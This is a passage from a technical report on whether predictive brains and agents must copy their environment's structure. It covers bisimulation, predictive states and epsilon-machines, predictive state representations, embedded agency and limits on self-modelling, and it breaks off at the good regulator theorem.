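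But anyone who watches the flips can predict them much better than the model does. After one head, the coin is nine times as likely to be biased towards heads as towards tails, so the next flip lands heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After ten heads in a row, a bias towards heads is about 3.5 billion times as likely as a bias towards tails, and the probability of another head is almost exactly 0.9.

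| | Bias redrawn | Bias fixed | One-state model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on the eleventh flip, earlier flips unseen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads after one head | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| Heads after ten heads | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ten heads in a row | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

The definition compares only the first row, which is what the two systems predict for each moment without using any earlier observations. It therefore misses the difference between the fixed coin and the model, which is only in how the flips depend on one another. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai note that their test uses beliefs updated by "pure dynamical prediction", with no new evidence. But they also compare these distributions to an active inference agent's beliefs, which change with new evidence.

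The one-state model has a surprise of log 2, or about 0.69, on every flip, while an agent that learns the bias lowers its average surprise towards 0.33. A model can therefore meet both conditions with about twice the surprise it needs, so the definition includes models that do not minimise free energy over time.

The coin is consistent with the broader view that only the predicted observations have to match, but it shows that whole sequences of observations have to match, which is the same as making the right prediction after every possible history. This is also the proposal's stated aim. Matching whole sequences requires more of the model, because to predict the fixed coin perfectly, an agent must keep track of how many more heads than tails it has seen, or of something that carries the same information.

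### Keeping the observations

Baltieri has since accepted that averaging is not enough. Baltieri and Virgo (2026), in *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation*, call the comparison "too coarse" for agents that must act on what they observe along the way. They trace the problem to automata theory, where the usual question is only whether a machine accepts a word after reading all of it. No one observes the intermediate outputs in that setting, so they can't be used for updating.

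Their remedy pairs each observation with the state that follows it. The averaging step now produces a joint distribution over observations and next states, which they split into the probability of each observation and a belief about the next state given that observation. The resulting machine is *unifilar*, meaning that its present state, the action and the observation together determine its next state. Virgo had developed this kind of machine in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (2023). The new paper proves that the unifilar machine comes from the same general construction as the averaged version, applied to a different type of system.

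For the fixed coin, the joint probability of heads and the 0.9 bias is 0.45, and the joint probability of heads and the 0.1 bias is 0.05. Heads therefore has probability 0.5. After heads, the belief is (0.9, 0.1), and the probability of another head is 0.82. The one-state model has no state that predicts this, so the two models are no longer equivalent. For the redrawn coin, each of the four combinations of outcome and next bias has probability 0.25. The belief returns to (0.5, 0.5) after either outcome, so the one-state model still matches.

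Under the corrected comparison, two systems are equivalent if, for any sequence of actions, they assign the same probability to any given sequence of observations. The only restriction on these probabilities is that an observation cannot depend on later actions.

Kori and Watanabe (2026), in *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability*, independently developed a similar construction. They point out that the averaged distributions in the 2025 proposal change deterministically, whereas an agent's beliefs change randomly because they depend on which observation arrives. Their method splits the averaged distribution by observation. They use it to prove that the best total reward an agent can expect in a POMDP equals the best it can expect in the corresponding belief MDP, which they say the earlier paper had not established. In their example, an agent can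 expect a total reward of 2 in both the POMDP and the belief MDP, compared with 2.5 if it could see the hidden states.

### How different can equivalent models be?

Baltieri had compared whole sequences a few months before the coalgebraic proposal. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask what a simulated world must contain for engineers to test an AI agent in it before release. They start from the philosophers' story of a brain in a vat, which a computer supplies with signals so plausible that the brain cannot tell it has no body. The agent likewise has access to its world only through an *interface*, the probabilities of outcome sequences given action sequences. However clever the agent is, it cannot distinguish the original world from a world model that generates the same interface.

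They show that every interface has at least one such model, whose state is the complete record of past actions and outcomes. They compare it to Funes, the Jorge Luis Borges character who cannot forget anything. For the fixed coin, this model consists of a growing list of heads and tails and a rule that assigns a probability of heads to each list, with no variable for the coin's bias.

Rosas and colleagues then ask how small a model can get. Merging equivalent states preserves the interface but does not always produce the smallest model. For example, a machine might have three states. In the first it always emits heads, in the second it always emits tails, and it never leaves either one. In the third, it is equally likely to emit heads and move to the first state or to emit tails and move to the second. No two of these states behave alike, so merging cannot remove any. But a machine with only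 the first two states, equally likely to start in either, produces the same sequences with the same probabilities as the three-state machine started in its third state.

Smaller models can also be harder to interpret. If a model's "probabilities" can be negative, one can always reduce a finite model to the smallest possible number of states, and the predicted observations still have ordinary probabilities. But one can't run such a model to see which hidden states it passes through, and its states no longer describe a world in any ordinary way.

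These results bear on Kiefer and Hohwy's claim that two very different networks of causes are unlikely to produce the same sensory input. Rivals to a true model are easy to construct, since a complete record of the past always provides one. Kiefer and Hohwy would have to argue that brains are unlikely to *learn* these rivals, perhaps because a brain could not store such a record. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on facts about memory and learning as well as on accurate prediction.

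Equivalent models still share the information needed to make the same predictions. Merging the histories that lead to the same predictions gives the *predictive states*, so some structure is still relevant to the debate.

### The actions an agent never takes

Equivalence also depends on which actions one considers. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a hidden binary state that works much like the coin. The action *reset* redraws the state at random, and *hold* leaves it unchanged. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the state.

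If the agent can hold any number of times, perfect prediction requires infinitely many beliefs, because each further reading of the same state can add evidence. But suppose a simple controller chooses the actions. It resets, holds once or twice, and then resets again, so it never gets more than three readings of one state. Five predictive states are then enough to describe everything that happens between controller and environment. A model of the environment restricted to this controller's actions has six states, the extra one standing for any action the controller never takes.

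The restricted model gives a precise meaning to Clark's idea that a brain can get by with a sparse model. An agent that always resets could use the one-state model of the coin without loss. But such a model is equivalent to the environment only while the agent keeps to its habits. If the agent began to hold, it would have no basis for using the evidence it collected. Baltieri and colleagues warn that a compact model learned from an agent's own behaviour may describe the agent and its environment together, rather than the environment alone.

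### Limits of the proposal

The coalgebraic proposal covers only discrete systems. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai explain that continuous probabilities make bisimulation harder to define, and leave that case to later work. Their formal account therefore does not yet apply to the light-seeking vehicle or the cruise control, whose models both use continuous quantities.

They also consider only perception and leave out how an agent chooses its actions. An active agent can make a prediction come true, as the vehicle does with its wheels. Such a prediction is useful before it is true, and a definition that compares the model's predictions with what the environment does under given actions cannot explain why.

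Some action-oriented models also fall short of exact equivalence, such as the bacterium's two-state model, which ignores distance. A theory of good-enough models would need a way to measure how far two systems are from equivalence. Machine learning researchers already use bisimulation metrics for this, and Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai mention them as a form of approximation. But Rosas and colleagues caution that merging states that are only roughly alike distorts the interface.

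Finally, the proposal describes how a model relates to its environment once the two match, but does not explain how an agent learns such a model. The agents of Torresan and colleagues, for example, learn tables of probabilities that approximate the environment's own observation and transition rules. This moves their models towards a copy of the environment, which is more than equivalence requires. Baltieri, Torresan and Nakai know of no method for learning an equivalence between two systems that avoids merging equivalent states within one system. They point out that one can treat the two systems as a single larger system and merge equivalent states inside it. With the four-state and six-state cycles, this would sort the ten states into two groups of five. A theorist who can list the states of both systems could use this method, but an agent could not, because it never sees the environment's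 hidden states.

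## Can a brain copy a world more complex than itself?

Critics of copying often argue from size. As *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* reports their objection, the brain cannot be a structural copy of its environment because the environment is "necessarily more complex than the brain". The argument has three premises:

1. A model isomorphic to the environment has exactly one state for each state of the environment.
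2. The environment has more states than the brain.
3. A brain cannot run a model that has more states than the brain itself.

It follows that no brain runs a model isomorphic to its environment.

Tschantz and colleagues make a more cautious claim, that organisms generally cannot model their environment comprehensively in practice. A similar idea in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, is called the *big world hypothesis*. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues explain in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) that an agent in a big world may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution, and should keep adapting instead.

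The first premise is true by definition, but the counting argument works only if the numbers are finite. The whole numbers can be paired one-to-one with the even numbers, even though the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold no more than 10^120 bits. If that is right, the number of states is enormous but finite.

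The third premise is about running a model, which takes more memory than describing one. The rule "add one to a counter with a trillion trillion digits" fits on a postcard, but nobody could remember the counter's current value. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very approximately. So the argument shows that a small brain cannot keep track of every state its description of the world allows, not that the description must be false. An agent that is unsure which state the world is in generally needs even more memory, because it has to keep a probability for each possible state.

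The second premise is plausible for a forest or a city, but "necessarily" is too strong. In active inference, the environment is whatever lies outside the agent and interacts with it, which may be very simple. The grid-world agents of Torresan and colleagues ran on computers with far more memory than a grid requires. Lewandowski and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, where designers can in principle make an agent larger than its environment.

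### An agent inside its own world

A world that includes the agent is necessarily more complex than the agent's brain. Demski and Garrabrant compare Alexei, who plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, with Emmy, who is a part of the world she is trying to understand and therefore smaller than it. Suppose Emmy's brain has m possible states, the rest of the world has k, and every combination can occur. The whole world then has m × k states. If k is at least 2, her brain would need at least twice as many states as it has to represent each state of the world differently. A bigger brain would not help, because it would make the world bigger too.

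A map of a park painted on a board in that park has the same problem. A complete map would show the board, the map on the board, the board on that map, and so on. Such a map involves no contradiction, but it requires infinitely fine detail.

Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random.

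In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) prove a related limit on a system's knowledge of itself. No measuring process inside a finite system can determine its own size or its complete input-output behaviour. Except in trivial cases, such a process takes more bits to build than it reads, so it cannot count its own parts. Adding a supervisory component does not help, because one component cannot fully determine what another can measure.

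Fields and colleagues conclude that every system can receive some inputs it cannot predict. Minimising free energy would push a system and its surroundings towards zero prediction error, but at that limit the two would be entangled, a quantum condition in which they no longer count as separate systems. This makes it awkward to read the free energy principle as a drive towards perfect mirroring, because an agent that achieved it would no longer exist as an agent.

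Fields and colleagues also conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", which seems too strong. They argue that a system cannot in general test its model of itself, but an incomplete model may still be right about what it includes. For example, a park map can show the paths correctly even if it leaves out the board it is displayed on.

An agent that is part of the world it models faces a further problem, which more memory would not solve. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map of the route can be accurate. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who try to predict each other face a similar problem. If each plays every move with probability one third, both can correctly believe this about the other, but neither can predict the other's next move.

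Even unlimited computing power does not remove the difficulty. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate, but no program could implement AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI therefore does not consider any world containing a second AIXI, so proofs that assume the true world is among those it considers do not apply there.

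Most work on predictive processing avoids these problems by requiring the model to cover less of the world. In *A coalgebraic perspective*, the generative process is only the relevant part of the environment and excludes the brain, so a model of it need not contain itself. The problem of the road returns, though, when the relevant part includes people who respond to the agent's predictions.

### Who claimed a full copy?

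The argument from size rules out an isomorphism between the brain and its whole environment. It does not rule out any weaker relation, such as the homomorphism from the four-state world to its two-state model. A brain can also resemble part of its environment, or copy that part exactly.

*A coalgebraic perspective* describes a "prominent interpretation" on which the brain becomes a copy of the environment. It cites several works for the idea that the model recapitulates the world's structure, including those of Gładziejewski, Kiefer and Hohwy, and Ramstead and colleagues. None of these researchers requires a full copy, and even Kiefer and Hohwy, the strictest of them, require only a homomorphism. Other cited works rely on the synchronisation map, which matches only averages.

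So the argument refutes a position that these authors do not hold, although phrases like "recapitulates the causal structure of the world" are easy to misread that way. It is still relevant to their view, because if the brain can copy only part of the world, they have to say which part and what the brain loses by leaving out the rest.

### What a small brain cannot predict

If an environment cycles through eight states that show the letters A to H in order, an agent needs at least eight internal states to always predict the next letter correctly. Each internal state produces only one prediction, so an agent with seven would make the same prediction at two or more points in the cycle, although a different letter follows each.

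An agent that can see the present letter could predict the next one by looking it up in a table, without remembering anything. Whatever carries the prediction would still need eight states, because the agent has to respond to eight letters in eight ways.

The agent loses at least one correct guess per cycle for each state it lacks. With seven states, it can be right seven times out of eight, and its average surprise is at least 0.17. With four, it is right at most half the time, and its average surprise is at least 0.69, the same as for a fair coin. With one, it can only guess among the eight letters, and its average surprise is at least 2.08. More generally, Lewandowski and colleagues state that for any agent with finitely many internal states, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot realise.

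A small agent may mistake its own limits for randomness in the world. *Synchronizing to the Environment* points out that how random an environment appears depends partly on how much data an observer collects and how it represents that data. A perfectly regular cycle can look like a series of coin flips to the agent with four states.

The number of states in the world is therefore a poor measure of how many internal states a brain needs to predict it. If the eight states showed A and B alternately, two internal states would be enough. In other worlds a perfect predictor needs more states than the world has, as in the example from Baltieri and colleagues in which the agent can hold or reset a hidden binary state.

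An agent can also save memory by making errors that do not matter to it, but how much it can ignore depends on how far ahead it has to act. Suppose only H brings food. An agent with two states, one for "the last letter was G" and one for everything else, always knows whether food comes next. If it needs two steps' warning to reach the food, it also has to recognise F, which takes a third state.

### Learning when the true model does not fit

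An agent whose models are all simpler than its environment can still learn to predict about as well as the best of them. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, if a Bayesian agent gives one of its models a prior probability p, its total surprise will never exceed that model's by more than −log p. For a prior of one in a hundred, the excess is at most about 4.6, however long the agent observes.

This guarantee covers only predictions. When none of the agent's models is true, the agent may estimate hidden variables badly, fail to identify causal structure, or shift its confidence between models forever. That weakens the argument from success, which infers from an organism's reliable predictions that its model has roughly the world's causal structure. A brain too small to hold a true model may predict nearly as well as it can while getting the causes wrong.

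Relearning can make up for some of the missing capacity. A world might alternate A and B for a thousand steps, then C and D for a thousand, then E and F, with the pairs returning in an order that follows no finite rule. No finite model can contain the whole sequence, but an agent that remembers only the current pair and notices when it changes will predict nearly every letter. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that stops learning does worse on *interactivity*, their measure of roughly how much an agent's past helps to predict its future behaviour when that behaviour is complex. In the form they compute, interactivity is zero if the agent's predictor stops changing, so the proof provides little evidence about whether an animal must keep learning.

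### How does an agent find what is relevant?

Defenders of structural copying and defenders of action-oriented models both answer the argument from size by saying that the brain models only what is relevant. This is reasonable, but an agent would need to know a good deal about the world already to know which details matter. *A coalgebraic perspective* says that a generative model is only as good as the performance it makes possible. An agent can use that standard to judge a model it has already tried, but not to choose which model to try next.

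Prediction errors can help an agent decide which states to distinguish. Suppose an agent in the eight-letter world treats A and B as the same state. That state is sometimes followed by B and sometimes by C, while each of the agent's other states has only one successor. If it splits the state in two, the errors stop. In a world that only alternates A and B, an agent with one state for each letter would make no such errors, so it would have no reason to split either state. An agent can therefore start with a coarse model and add detail where errors persist. It cannot always tell in advance whether an error comes from merging states it should have kept separate or from real randomness, and some mistakes are too harmful to learn from. An animal that treats edible and poisonous mushrooms as one kind may not survive its first error, so some distinctions presumably have to come from evolution.

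Engineers can also use an outside source to determine what is relevant for an agent. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to identify which actions a situation makes possible, so that the agent can plan with a partial model that covers only those actions. The agent then doesn't have to work out what is relevant itself, but the language model must have learned it from somewhere.

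### Growing a model

Splitting a state changes a model's structure, and it is not obvious that predictive processing can explain such changes. Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues (2022), in *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision*, argue that existing accounts only adjust the parameters of a fixed structure. They mainly criticize *model expansion*, a method Ryan Smith and colleagues proposed in 2020, in which the agent starts with "spare slots", hypotheses that predict nothing in particular. After each observation, the agent finds the hypothesis that best explains it and adjusts that hypothesis to fit. If the hypothesis was a spare slot, the agent now has a new concept. Rutar and colleagues object that this only changes a label, since the total number of hypotheses stays the same.

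They prove that an agent with a fixed set of hypotheses will have at least one of two defects if the world contains more categories than the agent has hypotheses. They define a hypothesis as representing a category if it is the agent's best explanation for every member.

- In *category conflation*, one hypothesis represents two categories. For example, an agent may take ducks and geese for a single kind of bird, the "guck".
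- In *cognitive blindness*, no hypothesis represents a category. An agent that knows only flamingos, geese and swans may take an ostrich for any of the three, depending on the distance and the light.

If some category has no hypothesis that represents it, the result is blindness. If every category has one, the result is conflation, because there are more categories than hypotheses and at least two categories must share a hypothesis.

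The eight-letter argument applies to any finite brain, including one that adds hypotheses as it learns. Adding hypotheses can only stop an agent from getting stuck with the *same* confusions. Rutar and colleagues accept that people conflate categories too, but point out that a child who lumps ducks and geese together as "gucks" eventually learns that they are different.

A defender of spare slots could reply that neurons also exist before they take on a particular role, so a large stock of blank hypotheses may be a fair model of one lifetime's learning. Rutar and colleagues doubt that evolution could have provided the right number, given that people keep inventing categories such as "neutrino" and "blockchain". But blank slots can take on new categories as easily as old ones, so a large enough stock might do. The slots are less help with other kinds of learning. Rutar and colleagues list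 ten minimal changes to a model's structure and suggest what might trigger each, including these:

| Change | Example | Possible trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Add a variable | A child learns that bacteria exist | An observation is new to every existing variable |
| Remove a variable | A child stops believing in Santa Claus | The variable's prior probability falls below a threshold |
| Remove a causal link | Someone decides that watering does not affect an aloe's colour | The link improves predictions too little to justify its complexity |
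| Merge two values | A listener decides that two sounds are both "r" | The two values predict nearly the same observations |
| Split a value | A culture adopts the distinction between blue and green | The observations under one value vary too much |

They offer the triggers only as suggestions, and say that finding the real ones would take a research project each, if not more.

Statisticians already have methods, called *Bayesian non-parametrics*, that let the number of hypotheses grow or shrink as data arrive. Rutar and colleagues think these methods cover only part of their list because, as far as they know, the methods cannot discover new variables or causal links. They also object that the methods change a model only to make future observations more probable, whereas people may also want an explanation to be informative.

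*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) addresses causal links directly by having the agent infer the network of causes. In the simplest version, the network never changes, and the agent infers it much as it would any other fixed quantity. In more complex versions, the network changes over time, as in a game whose levels become more complicated, and the agent treats it as the hidden state of a POMDP, which its own actions may affect. The agent therefore learns new causal links through ordinary Bayesian inference, which Rutar and colleagues consider insufficient.

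They could answer that such an agent still chooses from a range of networks that its designers specified. If that range is finite, their proof applies to this agent too. If it includes networks of every size, the agent never runs out of hypotheses, but a finite brain can examine only a few at a time, and which networks it finds will depend on where it starts looking.

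## What structure does perfect prediction force on a model?

In the eight-letter world, an agent that always predicts the next letter correctly needs at least eight internal states. Computational mechanics, a theory James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, extends this kind of argument to random worlds. A perfect predictor in such a world assigns every possible future the correct probability given the past. The theory identifies which histories of observations every perfect predictor must distinguish. These distinctions need not correspond to anything in the mechanism that produces the observations.

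### Histories that imply the same future

Two histories h and h′ belong to the same *predictive state* if, for every possible sequence f of future observations:

P(f | h) = P(f | h′)

The four-state world that emits A, B, A, B has two predictive states, one for histories that end in A and one for histories that end in B.

In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield describe how to build these groups in steps. The method first groups histories by the probabilities of the next observation, then splits the groups by the probabilities of the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. Suppose state 4 emits C, so that the world cycles through A, B, A, C. Histories ending in B and those ending in C are both followed by A, so the first step puts them together. The second step separates them, because the next two observations are A, C after a B and A, B after a C.

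### Why a perfect predictor cannot do with less

Remembering the predictive state is as useful for prediction as remembering the whole past, because the probability of each future is the same for all histories that share a state. The predictive state is therefore a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that loses no relevant information.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that any other memory of the past that predicts equally well must separate histories at least as finely, except perhaps for a set of histories with probability zero. To see why, suppose an agent confuses two equally common histories in a world of 0s and 1s. After one history, a 0 cannot come next, and after the other it has probability 1/4. The agent's best prediction is that a 0 comes next with probability 1/8 in both cases. Its average surprise is then 0.38 nats, compared with 0.28 if it had kept the histories apart. Mixing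 different predictions always produces one that is more uncertain than the originals were on average.

The predictive states are therefore the *minimal* sufficient statistic, and they are unique up to relabelling. The memory states of any perfect predictor map onto the predictive states in a way that preserves how they change as observations arrive, so the map is a homomorphism in this report's terms. Perfect prediction thus forces real structure on a model, and even Clark's sparse models need at least this much structure to predict perfectly. But the result does not determine how a brain would encode the predictive states, and it allows the brain to draw any number of further distinctions.

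The theorem assumes a stationary process and an observer who has seen its unlimited past. An observer who has already watched the coin with the fixed bias for an unlimited time knows the bias, so there are only two predictive states. An observer who starts from scratch also has infinitely many possible *transient* states before learning the bias, one for each possible surplus of heads over tails.

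### Two hidden states, infinitely many predictive states

*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) includes an example of a world with two hidden states, labelled X and Y here. From X, the world emits a 1, then stays in X or moves to Y with equal probability. From Y, it either emits a 1 and stays in Y or emits a 0 and returns to X, again with equal probability.

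After a 0, the world must be in X. Suppose n ones follow. The world may have stayed in X throughout, or it may have moved to Y after any one of the n ones. Each of these n + 1 paths has probability (1/2)ⁿ, and all but the first end in Y. Therefore:

P(Y) = n / (n + 1)

P(next symbol is 0) = n / (2(n + 1))

| Ones since the last 0 | Probability of Y | Probability that a 0 comes next | Share of the time |
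|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 5/64 |

The probability of a 0 keeps rising towards one half without reaching it, so every count is a separate predictive state, and a perfect predictor of this two-state world needs infinitely many. The predictor's memory holds about 2.71 bits on average, compared with one bit for the world's state.

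This does not contradict the minimality result, which concerns summaries of past observations, because the hidden state is not such a summary. If the world is in X, the next symbol is certain to be a 1, but an observer who has just seen a 1 cannot know this. The observer has to infer the hidden state from past symbols, a step that generating the sequence does not require.

The example also shows why the usual name for predictive states, *causal states*, is misleading. The number of ones since the last 0 has no effect on what this world does next, which depends only on whether the world is in X or Y.

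Any brain could hold a copy of this mechanism, contrary to the argument from size. But the agent needs infinitely many internal states to represent its changing belief about whether the world is in X or Y.

### When the predictive states do match the world

The difficulty in the two-state source comes from X, which can emit a 1 and then go to either state. Another of Travers and Crutchfield's examples, the Even Process, also has two hidden states but lacks this feature. From the first state, the process either emits a 0 and stays or emits a 1 and moves to the second. From the second, it always emits a 1 and returns to the first. Once an observer has seen a 0, they can work out the hidden state from whether an even or odd number of 1s has followed. The predictive states then correspond one-to-one with the hidden states.

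Travers and Crutchfield prove that this happens in every finite world, without actions, that meets three conditions:

- The world can get from any hidden state to any other.
- The present hidden state and the symbol it emits together determine the next hidden state.
- No two hidden states give the same probability to every future.

In such a world, the smallest perfect predictor is isomorphic to the mechanism. This is the best theorem for the view that good prediction requires a copy, but its second condition fails whenever the world changes at random in a way that the observation does not reveal, as most natural environments presumably do. According to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), mechanisms that break this condition generically have infinitely many predictive states. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) adds that there may even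 be uncountably many.

A deterministic world meets the second condition automatically. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) studies robots in such worlds. A robot is surprised, in the paper's sense, if two series of motor commands leave it in the same internal state but lead to different sensor readings. If the robot can try every series of commands and is never surprised, its internal system is behaviourally equivalent to the environment. If the robot also merges all the internal states it can, and no two environment states behave alike, the internal system is isomorphic to the environment.

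Very little sensing may be enough for this. Imagine a robot on a ring of eight rooms that can only step clockwise and hears a bell in only one room. It needs eight internal states to predict the bell, because each room is a different number of steps from it. Weinstein and colleagues prove more generally that a sensor that picks out a single position is enough, given mild conditions on how the robot moves. They say in the abstract that minimising surprise leads to an isomorphic internal model, which is too strong without the proviso, because a surprise-free robot in the four-state world of As and Bs would need only two internal states.

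### Describing a world by tests

When an agent can act, histories include its actions. Two such histories belong to the same predictive state if future observations have the same probabilities after either one, under *every* possible series of future actions. In *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), Nix Barnett and Crutchfield develop this version and call the resulting machine the ε-transducer. The ε-transducer can also have infinitely many states when the hidden mechanism is small. In one of their examples, the two-state source receives an input that affects what it emits but not how its hidden state changes, and the new system still has infinitely many predictive states.

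Researchers in artificial intelligence developed a closely related idea, the *predictive state representation*. A *test* is a series of actions paired with a series of observations, and it succeeds if the actions produce those observations. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes a system by an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test. Each entry is the probability that the test succeeds after that history. The paper treats this table as the system itself, since defining it requires no assumptions about hidden states.

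If the table has finite rank k, the agent only needs to track the probabilities of k *core tests*, because the probability of any other test is a weighted sum of theirs. The agent's state is then a list of k predictions about what it would observe if it took certain actions.

In the two-state source, the next symbol can only be a 0 or a 1, and these two one-step tests are the core tests. Their probabilities sum to one, so the agent needs to keep only r, the probability that the next symbol is 0. After a 0, it sets r to 0. After a 1, it applies this rule:

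new r = 1 / (4(1 − r))

Starting from 0, the rule gives 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, as in the table above. The agent predicts perfectly with one number and a short formula, and neither mentions X or Y. (Storing r exactly still means telling infinitely many values apart.)

But r is always half the probability of Y, so an experimenter who found a brain signal that tracked r could describe it equally well as a prediction of the next symbol or as a belief about the hidden state. The predictor's success gives no reason to prefer either description.

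Singh and colleagues prove that a POMDP with k hidden states has a table of rank at most k. Every row is an average of k basic rows, one for each hidden state, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each state is. The infinitely many predictive states of the two-state source therefore lie on a line between the predictions for X and those for Y. The number of hidden states limits how many dimensions the predictive states occupy, but not how many predictive states there are.

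The reverse does not hold. Singh and colleagues cite a system devised by Herbert Jaeger whose table has rank 3, but no model with finitely many hidden states can generate the system. A predictive state representation can describe it with a short list of predictions because the weights in its update rules may be negative, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP.

Many different sets of tests can usually serve as the core tests, so two perfect predictors might track different ones, although each could calculate the other's predictions from its own. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) calls finding a set of core tests the *discovery problem*, which must be solved before learning the update rules.

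### Many models, one set of predictive states

An agent can represent the same observations with many different hidden-state models and hold Bayesian beliefs about the states of any of them. Rosas and colleagues prove that if the agent merges all the beliefs that lead to the same predictions, it arrives at the same predictive states whichever model it started from. Kiefer and Hohwy's two very different networks of causes would therefore have the same predictive states if they produced the same observations under every series of actions.

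The merging can be drastic. Imagine a fair coin and a hidden lamp. After heads, someone switches the lamp on with probability 2/3 and otherwise leaves it alone. After tails, they switch it off with probability 2/3 and otherwise leave it alone. If p is an observer's probability that the lamp is on, then:

after heads, new p = p/3 + 2/3

after tails, new p = p/3

Every sequence of flips leads to a different p, so a Bayesian observer who tracks the lamp keeps a complete record of past flips. But the next flip is always fair, so there is only one predictive state, and tracking the lamp doesn't improve prediction even though the lamp is real. *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2020) describes a hidden mechanism of this kind, whose uncountably many belief states all give the same prediction as a single biased coin.

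Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot with a deck of 13 cards. The robot can move the front card to the back or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the front card is red or black. The deck has 13! possible orders, about six billion. They estimate that the robot needs only about 13² states, because it can count the red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. This count is enough to predict the next card on the first pass through the deck. But cards moved to the back return in the same order, so a perfect predictor also has to remember the order of the colours. With six red cards and seven black ones, that takes about 3,400 states. This is still far fewer than six billion, but the example shows how easy it is to underestimate the structure needed to predict *every* future.

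No single model is best for every purpose. The smallest model may have the negative "probabilities" described earlier, which would make it impossible to run. The smallest model that an agent can keep up to date from its observations is the ε-transducer, which may be infinite. Tracing an outcome back to its origins requires a model that can run backwards, and not every model can. In the card example, the model of the deck can't run backwards because the robot can shuffle the cards. If the robot could instead only move the front card to the back or the back card to the front, the model would be reversible.

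### Predicting the environment or the interaction

An agent might predict what it will observe for any actions it could take, or it might predict the stream of actions and observations that actually occurs. Baltieri and colleagues show that these tasks require different predictive states. They also consider a third task, predicting the agent's actions from its observations.

In the example described earlier, a controller can hold or reset a hidden binary state. After a reset, it first holds. If the reading is then 1, it holds again before resetting; otherwise it resets immediately. Predicting this controller takes only three predictive states.

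The interaction has five predictive states and the environment has infinitely many, but merging the environment's states can't produce the interaction's five. Suppose that in one history the reading is 1 after the reset and 0 after the first hold, and that in a second history these readings are swapped. In both histories the two readings cancel out, leaving the hidden state equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the histories belong to the same predictive state of the environment. But the controller resets after the first history and holds after the second, so they belong to different predictive states of the interaction.

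Baltieri and colleagues prove that if one considers only the actions the controller might take, the environment's predictive states are those of the interaction, possibly with some merged, plus one extra state for the actions that never occur. No such relation holds in general when all actions are considered.

So finding the interaction's five states in a brain would not show that the brain had a general model of its environment. The geometry of beliefs that researchers have found in trained neural networks does not show that those networks have one either.

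### Prediction that is only nearly perfect

No animal predicts its senses perfectly, and small errors change the picture a great deal. In the two-state source, an agent can ignore most of the infinitely many predictive states at almost no cost:

| What the agent remembers | Internal states | Average surprise per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.562 |
| Whether the last symbol was 0 or 1 | 2 | 0.477 |
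| Whether there have been no ones, one, or more since the last 0 | 3 | 0.471 |
| The exact number of ones since the last 0 | infinitely many | 0.470 |

With three states, the agent comes within 0.002 of perfect prediction. The distinctions it misses are between nearly identical predictions or between rare histories.

The number of these distinctions worth making depends on how much the agent has observed. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) fits data from the two-state source with predictive machines of one to five states. None of these machines can be correct, because the correct one has infinitely many states. The fitted machines' memory should grow with the amount of data, because more data can justify finer distinctions. An animal with limited experience would likewise have reason to use a small model, and the model's size would reflect that experience as well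 as the world.

The uniqueness result also fails when prediction is imperfect. An agent with seven states in the eight-letter world has to treat two positions in the cycle as the same. It could choose any of 28 pairs, and each choice gives the same average surprise. A theorem about perfect prediction therefore cannot determine which of these 28 models an animal will have. If a mistake about one letter harms the animal more than a mistake about another, its needs may determine which model it has.

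## Does controlling something require a model of it?

An animal has to stay warm, fed and uninjured, but it does not have to predict everything it senses. Meeting these needs is a problem of control, which may be easier than prediction. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without forecasting the weather. Yet many people think control requires a model, and often cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concluded that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system has to model it, and that a successful and efficient brain must therefore form models of its environment.

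### The good regulator theorem

One of Conant and Ashby's examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. Their set-up has four parts:

- D, the disturbances, such as the wind and the angle at which the bird appears;
- S, the events in the system to be regulated, here the movements of the bird and the gun;
- R, the events in the regulator, here the hunter's brain;
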